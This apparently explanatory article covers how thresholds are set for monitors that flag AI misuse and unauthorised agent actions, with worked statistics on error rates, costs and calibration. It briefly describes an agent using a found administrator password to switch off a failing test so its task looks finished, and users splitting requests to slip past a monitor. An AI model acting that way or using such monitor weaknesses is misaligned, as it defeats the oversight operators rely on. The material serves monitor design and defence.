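# Setting detection thresholds for AI misuse and anomalous agent actions when the signals keep changing

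## Scores, thresholds and signals that change

A detection threshold is the score above which a monitor of an AI system flags a case. The monitor scores each request, action or completed task, giving higher scores to more suspicious ones. When a score exceeds the threshold, the service may block the request, pass it to a less capable model or send it to a human reviewer. Choosing a threshold is hard because harmful and harmless cases have overlapping scores, harmful cases are rare, and the scores of both keep changing after the threshold is set.

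Monitors look for misuse by people and unauthorised actions by AI agents. An example of misuse is a user asking a chatbot to write a program that encrypts a hospital's files and demands a ransom. An agent is a language model that works through a task by taking actions, such as running commands or sending messages, and it can go beyond what its operator authorised. Suppose a company, intending no harm, sets an agent to repair a failing software test. The agent finds an administrator's password in a configuration file and uses it to switch the test off on the company's main server, which makes the task look finished.

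### Where the score comes from

Many monitors use a classifier, a model trained on examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless, which outputs a number for each new text. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes text. Running a probe needs little extra computation because the model already produces these activations. Cruder signals are counts of activity, such as how many requests an account sent in an hour, how many files an agent opened, or how often a login failed. These counts don't include what anyone wrote, but they can show that an account has begun to send requests faster than a person could type.

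A second language model can also read the transcript and grade it. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) studies agents that work in a team chat and may break a rule their operator gave them. Its grader is GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, which receives the operator's instructions, the task, the forbidden action, a record of what the agent has done, and a warning that benign actions sometimes look suspicious. The grader returns a suspicion score from 0 to 10. *Back to Basics* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 100. Its grader must score a transcript by the clearest evidence of malice in it, so one bad action counts in full however much useful work surrounds it.

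It is safer to assume that such a score only ranks cases, and to check its values against cases with known outcomes before treating them as probabilities. The *Back to Basics* prompt offers probability as one reading of the score, but it also sets 50 as the score for having no idea whether the agent did anything suspicious. These two instructions conflict where harm is rare, because a reader with no idea about a particular transcript should put the probability close to zero.

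The scale's wording and granularity also limit where a threshold can sensibly be set. The *Back to Basics* prompt requires evidence of malicious intent, independent of the unauthorised effect, for scores of 90 and above. If the grader follows that instruction, a threshold of 90 will miss an agent that exceeded its authority through carelessness, however much damage it did. On a scale from 0 to 10, if the grader answers in whole numbers, there are only ten possible thresholds between scores, and even the highest may flag more traffic than the reviewers can read.

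### Four outcomes, and the rates that describe them

A case is either harmful or benign, and the monitor either flags it or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. The invented figures below describe a monitor that has scored 10,000 conversations, 100 of them harmful.

| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 detections | 20 misses | 100 |
| Benign | 495 false alarms | 9,405 correct passes | 9,900 |
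| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Suppose a monitor checks 100 harmful cases and 9,900 benign ones, and flags 80 of the harmful cases and 495 of the benign ones. The detection rate, or true positive rate (TPR), is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, which is 80%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign cases that it flags, which is 5%. The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful, which is 1%. The flag rate is the share of all cases that the monitor flags, which is 575 out of 10,000, or 5.75%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, which is 80 out of 575, or about 14%.

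Precision is the figure that a reviewer feels, since it fixes how many of the cases on the desk deserve attention. It depends on the monitor and on the traffic together:

precision = (base rate × TPR) / (base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR)

The same monitor, with the same FPR and detection rate, will therefore have a different precision on every service that installs it.

Accuracy, the share of all cases that the monitor gets right, is close to useless here. The monitor in the table is right in 94.85% of cases, but a monitor that never raises a flag would catch nothing and still be right in 99% of them.

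All these rates also depend on the unit of alarm, meaning whether each flag applies to a message, an action, a whole agent run or an account. For example, if the FPR is 1% per action and a run consists of 50 actions whose scores vary independently, about 40% of benign runs will contain at least one false alarm.

### Two curves and a movable line

Signal detection theory is the standard account of decisions of this kind. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* introduces it with the example of deciding whether somebody is walking towards you on a foggy street at night. The sound of footsteps, a faint outline and perhaps a trace of perfume combine into a single number for the strength of the evidence. That number tends to be small when the street is empty and large when someone is there, but it varies between occasions even when nothing about the street has changed.

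A monitor's score behaves like the number on the foggy street. Benign conversations scatter around a low average score and harmful ones around a higher average. In the simplest version of the theory each group forms a bell curve, the normal distribution of statistics, and both curves have the same width. They overlap, because a chemistry teacher's question may score higher than a criminal's careful one. The distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread), is called d′, pronounced "d-prime":

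d′ = (average harmful score − average benign score) / standard deviation

The threshold is a vertical line across both curves. The area under the benign curve to the right of the line is the FPR, and the area under the harmful curve to the right is the detection rate. The next table is calculated from the normal distribution alone and covers four positions of the line for two monitors, one with a d′ of 2 and a better one with a d′ of 3.

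| Threshold, in standard deviations above the benign average | FPR | Detection rate, d′ = 2 | Detection rate, d′ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 97.7% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 84.1% | 97.7% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 50% | 84.1% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 15.9% | 50% |

With a d′ of 2, raising the threshold from 1 to 3 cuts the FPR by a factor of more than a hundred but increases the share of harmful cases missed from 15.9% to 84.1%. Any other change to the threshold also trades one kind of error for the other. Lowering it makes a monitor more sensitive but produces more false alarms, because the detector itself is no better. Reducing both misses and false alarms requires a better detector, as in the move from the third column to the fourth.

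The calculation also runs backwards, from measured rates to d′. Let z(p) be the point on a standard bell curve, with average 0 and standard deviation 1, below which a share p of the curve lies. Then

d′ = z(TPR) − z(FPR)

A worked case in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science shows why the conversion matters. Two people try to say which faces in a mixed set they have seen before. The first recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly claims to know 16% of the new ones. The second recognises 98% and wrongly claims 50%. Averaged over old and new faces, the first is right 84% of the time and the second 74%, but d′ is about 2 for both. Their memories separate old faces from new equally well, and the second person says "yes" on weaker evidence. Thresholds can affect the measured accuracy of monitors in the same way, so anyone who compares two monitors at the thresholds their makers set may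 discard the better one.

The formula fails when a test produces no false alarms, because z(0) is infinite. The usual fix, which the encyclopedia also gives, is to count half a false alarm instead of zero. For a monitor that flagged none of 500 benign transcripts, this gives an FPR of 0.1%. That figure depends mostly on the size of the test, and the true rate could be much higher or lower.

There is a good reason to use a single line instead of some more elaborate rule. At any score one can ask how much more often harmful cases produce that score than benign cases do. This is the likelihood ratio, the height of the harmful curve divided by the height of the benign one. As Landy shows, for two bell curves of equal width it obeys

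ln(likelihood ratio) = d′ × x − d′² / 2

where ln is the natural logarithm and x is the score in standard deviations above the benign average. With a d′ of 2 the ratio is 1 at x = 1, midway between the curves, and about 55 at x = 3. It always rises with the score, so a cut-off on the score does everything that a cut-off on the evidence itself could do. Where the cut-off belongs is a separate matter, which turns on how rare harm is and on what each kind of error costs.

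Real scores may not follow bell curves, and the two groups often have different spreads. When the spreads differ, the likelihood ratio may not always rise with the score. The far right tail of the benign scores matters most because a monitor with a very low FPR has to operate there, and this is also where the bell curve is least reliable. The bell-curve model helps explain what a threshold does, but it's a poor basis for setting one precisely.

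### The whole range of thresholds at once

Each threshold gives an operating point, which is a pair of numbers: the FPR and the detection rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the FPR for every possible threshold. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so high that nothing is flagged, to the top right, where everything is. A monitor that scores at random produces a straight diagonal between those corners, and a better monitor produces a higher curve that bows further towards the top left. Changing a monitor's threshold only moves the operating point along its existing curve.

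Researchers often summarize the ROC curve by the area under it, the AUROC. This equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science recommends the AUROC for applied work because it doesn't assume that scores follow bell curves, which often makes it more robust than d′. When the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the AUROC depends only on d′. A d′ of 2 gives an AUROC of 0.92, and a d′ of 3 gives 0.98.

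An AUROC of 0.92 is a poor guide to how a monitor will perform in service. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, and most of the area lies at false positive rates too high for any large service. If reviewers can handle one false alarm per 10,000 benign conversations, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.92 catches about 4% of harmful conversations under the equal-width model. A second monitor has the same AUROC, but its harmful scores spread twice as widely as its benign ones, and their average is about 3.2 benign standard deviations above the benign average. At the same false positive rate, it catches about 39%, or about nine times as many harmful conversations. A more useful measure for a buyer is the detection rate at the false positive rate the service can tolerate.

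The word "receiver" in "receiver operating characteristic" (ROC) comes from radar, where operators had to tell aircraft from noise. In *The theory of signal detectability* (1954), Peterson, Birdsall and Fox generalised the problem to deciding whether a voltage that varies over a period of time is noise alone or a signal plus noise, and finding the receiver that would decide best. Tanner and Swets applied the idea to people trying to see faint lights against a uniform background in *A decision-making theory of visual detection* (1954). Their experiments in *The human use of information* (1954) showed that observers tended to act in ways that maximised their expected gain. Green, who recalls in *A homily on signal detection theory* (2020) that he joined Tanner and Swets at the University of Michigan as an undergraduate, wrote *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966) with Swets. It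 became a founding text on the measurement of the senses, and researchers in medicine and machine learning later adopted ROC curves.

### How the signals change

In a laboratory, the experimenter controls how often the signal appears and how strong it is, but both can change when a monitor is in service. Drift is any change over time in the distribution of scores or in the base rate, and statisticians call signals that drift non-stationary. Five kinds of drift matter for AI monitoring, and they affect different parts of the two-curve picture.

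Benign traffic changes on its own. At the start of a university term, thousands of computer security students may begin to ask how well-known attacks work. These questions are harmless but score high. The right tail of the benign score distribution grows, so the same threshold produces more false alarms.

The base rate can also change while both curves stay the same. Suppose a forum where people trade recipes for misuse shuts down, and harmful conversations in the earlier example fall from 100 in 10,000 to 10 in 10,000. The monitor still catches 80% of harmful conversations and flags 5% of benign ones. But it now flags 8 harmful conversations and about 500 benign ones, so precision drops from 14% to 1.6%. The monitor will seem broken to reviewers, even though it hasn't changed.

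Sometimes the definition of "harmful" changes. Suppose a company that let its agents email customers directly forbids this from Monday. If the agents behave as before, their actions get the same scores, but some of the low-scoring ones are now violations. A classifier trained under the old rule will keep passing them until someone retrains it. A language model that receives the operator's instructions with every transcript, like the grader in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, can apply a new rule at once. But the new instructions may change the distribution of its scores, so the old threshold may no longer be appropriate.

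Updates to the monitored model can also change scores. Probes are the most exposed, because a new version of the model may represent the same sentence with quite different activations, making the scores from a probe fitted to the old version unreliable. Monitors that read text are less affected, but if the new version runs twice as many commands per task, its transcripts are longer and each contains more that might look odd.

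Finally, users adapt to the monitor. Someone whose request for ransomware is refused may ask for the encryption routine in one conversation and the ransom note in another, and neither request stands out alone. This moves the harmful curve left, towards the benign one, which lowers d′. Changing the threshold cannot restore the lost separation. This change is also the least likely to show up in the daily count of flags. In a service with 10 million conversations a day, one in 100,000 of them harmful, a monitor with an FPR of 0.1% raises about 10,000 false alarms a day. If users learn to cut its detection rate from 80% to 40%, the daily count of flags falls by 40, while the number of false alarms varies by about 100 from day to day by chance alone.

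## Choosing a threshold from costs, base rates and review capacity

Choosing an operating point on the ROC curve requires information from outside the monitor: how common harm is, what each kind of error costs, and how many flags people have time to check. The service in the earlier example has 10 million conversations a day, 100 of them harmful. At an FPR of 0.1%, its monitor catches 80 of the 100 and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so precision is only 0.8%. If the operator raises the threshold to bring the FPR down to 0.01%, the monitor catches about 58 and raises 1,000 false alarms, for a precision of 5.5%.

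These figures assume two bell curves of equal width and a generous d′ of about 3.93. *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory* (Scurich, John and Burns, 2022) lists published d′ values for tests ranging from polygraphs to tornado forecasts. Most are between 1 and 2, and values of 3 or more are rare. A monitor with a d′ of 2 would catch 14 harmful conversations a day at an FPR of 0.1%, and 4 at 0.01%.

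### The base-rate fallacy

In this service, fewer than 1 in 100 flags are correct when a monitor catches 80% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags only one benign conversation in 1,000. Someone who hears only those two rates will probably assume that a flag usually means harm. This mistake is the base-rate fallacy, which is judging a result by the test's error rates alone and ignoring how rare the thing sought is. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), illustrates it with a medical test that is right for 99% of the sick and 99% of the healthy. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, a person who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

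Axelsson studied software that searches computer logs for break-ins. He imagined a small office network that produces a million log records and suffers two intrusions a day, with each intrusion leaving traces in ten records. Counting ten records as one event gives 100,000 events a day and a base rate of one in 50,000. Even a detector that catches every intrusion then needs an FPR of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At an FPR of one in 1,000, the network's single security officer gets 100 false alarms a day. The officer might have time to check every alarm, but only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected people to stop caring about them.

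He concluded that false alarms limit such systems more than failures to recognise intrusions do. In published test results, several detectors had false positive rates ten to a thousand times higher than his requirement allowed, though a few came close to meeting it.

The arithmetic is sound, and it applies to AI monitoring wherever harm is as rare as in the running example. The claim about the officer's patience has weaker support. Axelsson knew of no experiments on security staff, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. He also acknowledged that his base rate was a subjective estimate and that he chose the ten-record event for convenience. Erbacher and colleagues (2022) revisited the argument in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* and called on researchers to study false positives as closely as true ones. Studying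 false positives could help an AI service too. If half of its false alarms come from students on one security course, fixing that one cause helps more than any change to the threshold.

A threshold with low precision can still be right. A smoke detector that goes off for burnt toast 50 times for every fire is worth keeping if each false alarm wastes a minute and a missed fire would destroy the house.

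### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

Let p be the probability that a conversation with a given score is harmful. Leaving it alone costs p × (cost of a miss) on average, and flagging it costs (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm), if correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging is cheaper when

p / (1 − p) > cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss

The left side is the odds of harm after seeing the score. By Bayes' theorem these equal the odds before seeing it, π / (1 − π), where π is the base rate, multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the score. Substituting gives the cost rule, which is to flag when

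likelihood ratio > ((1 − π) / π) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

A threshold expressed as a probability depends only on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad, the service should flag every conversation whose chance of being harmful exceeds about one in 10,000. The base rate matters only for converting scores into probabilities. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) gives an example from breast cancer screening, in which a radiologist might order further tests when the probability of cancer is above 5%, or above 2%. In its illustrative figures, lowering the threshold from 5% to 2% finds 95 of every 100 cancers instead of 80, but raises false alarms from 20 to 50 of every 100 healthy women. By the rule above, the 5% threshold is right if a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as a false alarm,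 and the 2% threshold is right if it is 49 times as bad.

Converting a detector's score into a probability of harm requires a base rate, which is a good reason to distrust a monitor that reports the probability itself. *Detectors should be characterized by likelihood ratios, not posterior probabilities* (Szolovits, 1999) recalls a debate over what "Certainty: 60" meant in an intrusion detector's report. A detector's designer can measure the likelihood ratio of a score, but the same ratio gives different probabilities of harm at a bank and a school, so each site has to calculate the probability from its own base rate.

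In the running example, suppose a miss costs 10,000 times as much as a false alarm. The required likelihood ratio is 99,999 / 10,000, or about 10. For bell curves of equal width, the corresponding threshold, in standard deviations above the benign average, is

x = ln(10) / d′ + d′ / 2 = 0.59 + 1.97 ≈ 2.55

This gives an FPR of about 0.54%. The monitor catches about 92 harmful conversations a day and raises 53,600 false alarms, or nearly 600 per catch. The stated costs justify this ratio. Compared with an FPR of 0.1%, the lower threshold adds 43,600 false alarms a day and catches about 12 more harmful conversations, which would justify over 100,000 false alarms.

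Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, used this kind of reasoning against Axelsson's proposal to judge detectors by a required false alarm rate. They compared operating points by expected cost per case, measured in false alarms:

expected cost = (1 − π) × FPR + C × π × (1 − TPR)

where C is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. They took their base rate from a 1998 test that simulated traffic at an Air Force base, with 43 intrusion attempts in 660,000 network sessions. With C at 500, the best setting for one detector was an FPR of 0.015% and a detection rate of 72%. That means about 31 real alarms and 99 false ones a day, so three alarms in four are false. Yet misses make up about 98% of the remaining expected cost. For this detector at these costs, false alarms are no longer the limiting factor.

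The cost rule assumes that the operator knows the base rate and can use one average cost for every miss and another for every false alarm. It also assumes that the ten-thousandth false alarm costs no more than the first. This last assumption can fail, as Axelsson's weary officer shows, if false alarms lead staff to ignore real alarms. Each false alarm then costs more than the minutes it takes to dismiss, and the threshold should be higher.

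### Fixing the false positive rate

Many operators won't put a number on the harm from a missed detection, and the Neyman–Pearson rule doesn't require one. The operator fixes the highest false positive rate it will accept and takes the threshold that catches the most harm within that limit. If the likelihood ratio rises with the score, this threshold is the score that the accepted share of benign traffic exceeds.

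No other way of choosing flags from the same scores can catch more harmful traffic at the same FPR. Flagging all conversations at a given score catches part of the harmful traffic but also raises the FPR, because some of those conversations are benign. The likelihood ratio is the share of harmful traffic caught per unit of FPR added, so the best plan is to start with the scores that have the highest ratio and work down until the FPR reaches its limit.

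The rule is practical because operators can apply it without estimating costs or a base rate. Its threshold depends only on benign traffic, which is plentiful. The next section covers how much benign traffic an operator needs for a very low FPR. The rule also lets operators make a promise users can understand, such as "we will interrupt no more than one harmless conversation in 1,000".

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, reverses the rule for checks that run before an AI agent acts. The operator fixes the share of forbidden actions that may slip through and minimises the share of permitted ones that the check blocks. This suits actions that can't be undone, such as sending money, but it can block many permitted actions. Ray had 23 language models judge 97 ordinary task instructions and 35 attack goals. With a target of at most 10% misses, one judge, Gemma-2-9B, blocked 78% of the ordinary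 tasks. With a target of 5%, every judge blocked everything, partly because 35 attack goals are too few to support a strict guarantee about misses.

### Flagging what people can review

Suppose reviewers must read every flagged conversation and the team can read 1,000 a day. The cost rule would flag more than 50 times that many. Under the capacity rule, the operator sets the threshold to flag as many conversations as the team can review. Here that is 1,000 in 10 million, or 0.01%, and the monitor catches about 58 harmful conversations alongside 942 false alarms. If decisions can wait until evening, the team can rank the day's conversations and read the top 1,000.

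This is the easiest rule to follow, because it needs no labelled examples and no estimates of costs or base rates. It assumes that each review takes about the same time and that it is sensible for the team's size to limit safety. The second assumption often fails. Suppose traffic doubles to 20 million conversations a day, of which 200 are harmful, and the team doesn't grow. To keep flags at 1,000 a day, the operator has to raise the threshold, so the detection rate falls from 58% to 51% and misses rise from 42 a day to 99. An operator who tracks only the number of flags won't notice the increase in misses.

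The cost rule remains useful here as a check on staffing. A second team of 1,000 reviews a day would catch only about seven more harmful conversations. If a miss costs 10,000 times as much as a false alarm, catching those seven is worth 70,000 false alarms, and the operator should hire the second team. An operator that won't hire it probably doesn't believe the 10,000 figure. The alternatives to hiring are a response that needs no reviewer, a second automatic check before people see the flags, and a better monitor. To catch 92 harmful conversations with 1,000 reviews, the monitor would need a d′ of about 5.1.

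### When nobody knows what a miss costs

The cost rule is hard to apply because nobody knows its main input, the average cost of failing to stop a conversation that might help someone attack a hospital, let alone release a pathogen. The table below applies the rule to the running example, with the cost of a miss rising tenfold from row to row.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Threshold, in standard deviations above the benign average | FPR | Harmful conversations caught, of 100 | False alarms a day |
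|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.72 | 0.01% | 58 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 3.14 | 0.085% | 79 | 8,500 |
| 10,000 | 2.55 | 0.54% | 92 | 53,600 |
| 100,000 | 1.97 | 2.5% | 98 | 247,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.38 | 8.4% | 99 | 837,000 |

Each tenfold change in the cost of a miss moves the threshold by ln(10) / d′, or 0.59 standard deviations. A tenfold error in the base rate would move it just as far, since harm that is ten times as common has the same effect as a miss that costs ten times as much. The objection is strongest on workload, because false alarms grow nearly thirtyfold between the second row and the fourth, while harmful conversations caught rise from 79 to 98.

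A guess that is wrong by a factor of ten can still preserve most of the monitor's value. Suppose the true figure is 10,000. With the right threshold, misses and false alarms together cost the equivalent of 137,000 false alarms a day. Guessing 1,000 raises that total to 222,000, and guessing 100,000 raises it to 271,000. Without a monitor, the total is a million. A wrong guess does more damage with a weaker monitor, because with a d′ of 2 each tenfold change moves the threshold by 1.15 standard deviations.

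The argument fails if a miss is treated as unboundedly bad, because the threshold then falls until the monitor flags everything and its score no longer matters. Ulvila and Gaffney's detector reaches that point at modest figures. If a miss is as bad as 500 false alarms, it is best to treat every session as an intrusion once more than about 0.7% of sessions are intrusions. The choice for an AI service in that position is whether to offer the capability at all. It also makes sense to give potential catastrophes their own monitor and threshold, so that their severity doesn't set the threshold for petty fraud.

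Fixing the FPR avoids an argument about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, but it still implies an answer. In the running example, when the FPR is 0.1%, about one in 1,200 of the conversations that score right at the threshold is harmful. An operator who sets the threshold there is acting as if a miss were 1,200 times as bad as a false alarm. An FPR of 1% implies a ratio of about 24,000, and an FPR of 0.01% implies about 100, so moving from 1% to 0.01% lowers the ratio by a factor of about 240. The ratio can also change while the FPR stays fixed. If harmful conversations become ten times rarer and the FPR stays at 0.1%, the ratio rises from 1,200 to 12,000.

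Scurich and colleagues note that fixing one error rate lets a screening agency avoid stating how bad a false positive is relative to a false negative, but they still regard the trade-off as a subjective value judgment. Even so, a fixed FPR is a reasonable way to run a monitor day to day if the operator works out the relative weight it implies for the two errors and someone responsible for the service is willing to defend that weighting.

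### Real score tails, and why the AUROC cannot choose

The figures for the running example all assume that scores follow bell curves, but real benign scores rarely do so far from their average. Suppose that one benign conversation in 1,000 looks exactly like a harmful one to the monitor, because novelists, nurses and security staff ask the same questions as criminals. Then 10,000 benign conversations a day score like harmful ones, and the threshold that should have produced 1,000 false alarms produces about 6,800. Raising the threshold further hardly improves precision, which can never exceed 1% because the lookalikes outnumber the 100 harmful conversations by 100 to 1 at any threshold.

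Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, found that the tails of real score distributions can depart from the bell curve in ways that the AUROC does not show. They tested detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a language model produce what it would normally refuse. The detectors used signals from inside the model, and the test covered four models and twelve families of attack. On Llama-2, a detector called MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 for a family of attacks that attach a suffix to a harmful request. At the measured FPR of 5.4%, bell curves of equal width with that AUROC would give a detection rate of about 73%, but MTK detected only 11.4% of the attacks. When the researchers let the FPR rise to 7.6%, MTK detected all of them, because most attack scores were bunched just below the original threshold.

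An operator can't choose a threshold from the AUROC, because it doesn't depend on a threshold, costs or the base rate, but the cost rule picks out one point on the ROC curve. The slope of the curve at any point equals the likelihood ratio at that threshold. In the running example, where a miss is as bad as 10,000 false alarms, the right operating point is where the slope is 10.

A detector with a higher AUROC can perform worse in deployment. On Llama-3, Tehabsim and colleagues measured a mean AUROC of 0.962 for MTK and 0.938 for a simple probe. With the threshold set for an FPR of 5%, MTK caught more attacks than the probe, 74% against 68%. At an FPR of 1%, MTK caught only 17%, while the probe caught 42%. That was the highest average among the internal detectors at 1%, although the attackers in these tests did not try to evade them. An FPR of 1% would still mean 100,000 false alarms a day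 in the running example.

For this reason, security researchers increasingly report the detection rate at a stated low FPR, as Carlini and colleagues had already urged. For checks on agents, Ray proposes that a buyer set a pass-or-fail requirement with two numbers, for example at most 5% misses and at most 10% of permitted actions blocked.

### Several thresholds on one score

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the service does after a flag. Ulvila and Gaffney count the responder's time and the disruption to users during the investigation, and note that both depend on the response. In an AI service, logging a harmless conversation takes a little storage and some of the user's privacy. A fallback sends the request to a less capable model instead of refusing it, so an innocent user gets a somewhat worse answer. Human review takes scarce staff time and exposes a private conversation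 to a stranger. A block stops legitimate work, and a ban can cut a person or a whole company off from a tool they depend on.

Responses also differ in how much harm they prevent, and a log prevents none unless someone acts on it. The cost of a miss in the formula should therefore be the harm the response would have prevented. When several responses are available, the choice between one and the next stronger one should depend on the extra harm the stronger one prevents and its extra cost to innocent users.

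Suppose that a harmful conversation in the running example does $10,000 of damage on average if nobody intervenes. Blocking a conversation prevents all the damage if it is harmful but costs $10 if the user is innocent. A fallback prevents $8,000 of the damage and costs $1, so it is worthwhile when the odds of harm exceed 1 to 8,000. Blocking instead of using the fallback prevents another $2,000 of damage and costs another $9, so it is worthwhile when the odds exceed 9 to 2,000, or about 1 to 220. The table compares using both responses with using either one alone at its own best threshold.

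| Policy | Benign conversations blocked a day | Benign conversations sent to the weaker model a day | Total cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block only | 8,500 | 0 | $299,000 |
| Fallback only | 0 | 45,500 | $320,000 |
| Fallback at a lower threshold, block at a higher one | 2,160 | 43,300 | $207,000 |

The dollar amounts are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them much. A second threshold reserves the harsher response for the cases with the strongest evidence and allows the milder one on weaker evidence. For diagnosis, Swets and colleagues likewise recommend two or three thresholds on one probability when the available actions differ in severity.

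An operator can also apply these rules together to one score. For example, it might set the fallback threshold from costs and the review threshold from the size of the team. For bans, if a wrongful ban does half as much harm as a correct ban prevents, the cost rule puts the threshold about 4.7 standard deviations above the benign average, where the bell curve predicts 12 wrongful bans a day. But if one benign conversation in 1,000 resembles a harmful one, at least 99% of bans would be wrongful at any threshold. A ban should therefore wait for evidence from outside the score, though a high score can put an account at the front of the review queue.

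An adversary can also learn where a fixed threshold is. Scurich and colleagues describe how the Transportation Security Administration avoids this problem when it selects passengers for quicker screening at American airports. Passengers with a lower estimated risk are more likely to be selected, but selection is never certain, so an attacker can't count on a low risk score to be selected. An AI service could similarly send a few random conversations below the threshold to human review, although this would use up reviews that could have gone to higher-scoring cases.

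Responding to an AI agent's action can change the later actions that the monitor has to judge. Ray ran an agent through 949 tasks with attacks planted in them, first without a check and then with a small language model that could block its actions. Successful attacks fell from 45 to 4, but the check blocked 78% of the agent's actions and the share of tasks completed fell from 25% to 18%. In a separate set of 389 paired runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the check and 5 succeeded only with it. A blocked agent tries something else, which is sometimes worse. An operator who estimates the effects of blocking from recordings of unmonitored agents will miss those cases, so the estimate should come from runs with the check switched on.

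## Estimating a threshold from a limited sample of ordinary traffic

An operator who has chosen a false positive rate usually estimates the threshold by scoring a sample of benign traffic, called a calibration set, and reading the threshold off the sorted scores. A very low rate requires a large calibration set, because the threshold then depends on the few highest scores.

### The empirical quantile

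The simplest estimate of the threshold is the empirical quantile, the score that the accepted share of the calibration set exceeds. With 1,000 benign conversations and a target false positive rate of 1%, the threshold is the score that ten of the conversations exceed.

Suppose the service in the running example has a target FPR of 0.01%, or 1,000 false alarms a day, and 10,000 benign conversations to calibrate on. It sets the threshold at the highest score among them. Averaged over many such samples, the FPR is on target, but each threshold depends on a single conversation, so the FPR varies widely between samples. About 5% of samples give fewer than about 50 false alarms a day, and another 5% give more than about 3,000.

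The relative error is roughly 1/√r, where r is the number of calibration scores at or above the threshold. An error of about 10% requires r = 100, which takes a million benign conversations at an FPR of 0.01%.

Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 data sets, each with 1,000 cases, about half of them benign. They drew the scores from two bell curves with a d′ of 2. In each data set, they chose the lowest threshold whose measured FPR was at most 5%. About half of these thresholds had a true FPR above 5%. Averaging the measured FPR over five parts of each data set did no better.

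### How many benign units a guarantee needs

Tong and colleagues' remedy is to move the threshold up the sorted list until the chance of exceeding the target is small. Let α be the highest acceptable FPR and δ the acceptable chance of exceeding it. The operator sorts n independent benign scores from lowest to highest and puts the threshold at the k-th. The true FPR exceeds α only if this score lies below the point that a share α of all benign traffic exceeds. For that to happen, at least k of the n scores must fall below the point, and each does so with probability 1 − α. Therefore

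P(true FPR > α) ≤ Σ C(n, j) × (1 − α)^j × α^(n − j), summed from j = k to n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j scores out of n. The operator takes the smallest k that brings this sum down to δ.

The strictest threshold the sample offers is its highest score, k = n, and there the sum shrinks to (1 − α)^n. Requiring this to be at most δ gives the minimum sample:

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

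| Highest acceptable FPR | Independent benign units needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.05% | 5,990 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The minimum sample size is about 3/α. The service in the running example receives 29,956 conversations in under five minutes, but it should sample them over a longer period so that they represent its traffic. An operator with only a few hundred recorded agent runs will find the minimum much harder to reach.

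Collecting more benign data raises the detection rate of the same monitor under the same guarantee. With the minimum sample of 2,995 benign conversations and a limit of 0.1%, the threshold is the highest score in the sample, and its FPR averages 0.033%. In the running example, a threshold with that FPR catches about 70 of the 100 harmful conversations, compared with 80 at 0.1%. With 100,000 benign conversations, the threshold is the 84th highest score, its FPR averages 0.084%, and the detection rate is only one or two percentage points lower than at 0.1%.

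General-purpose error bounds are far too loose here. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) describes a calibration step in which the true FPR can exceed the target by up to √(log(2/δ) / (2m)) for m benign units. With 10,000 units and 95% confidence, this margin is 1.4 percentage points. That may be tolerable for a target of 20%, but reducing the margin to 0.01 points would take about 184 million units. The bound is loose because it has to hold across the whole range of scores at once, whereas Tong and colleagues' rule exploits the small number of scores in the tail.

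The false-alarm guarantee requires independent units. Three thousand messages from 100 accounts are not 3,000 independent units, because messages from the same account resemble each other. If a flag applies to a whole agent run, each run should contribute one score, usually its highest, because false alarms accumulate over a run. The operator must also finish building the monitor before calibrating it, and calibrate it on cases not used to train it. Even then, the guarantee covers only benign traffic, so a monitor that never flags anything satisfies it without detecting any misuse.

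### Conformal p-values

Conformal methods make the same comparison separately for each new case. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study the following quantity, written here for scores that rise with suspicion:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1)

If four of 999 benign conversations score at least as high as a new one, the new one's p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005, counting the new one itself. The operator flags every conversation with a p-value of α or less. A new benign conversation from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so its chance of being flagged is at most α, whatever the shape of the score distribution. The probability that a conversation is benign also depends on the base rate of misuse, so it is not the same as the p-value.

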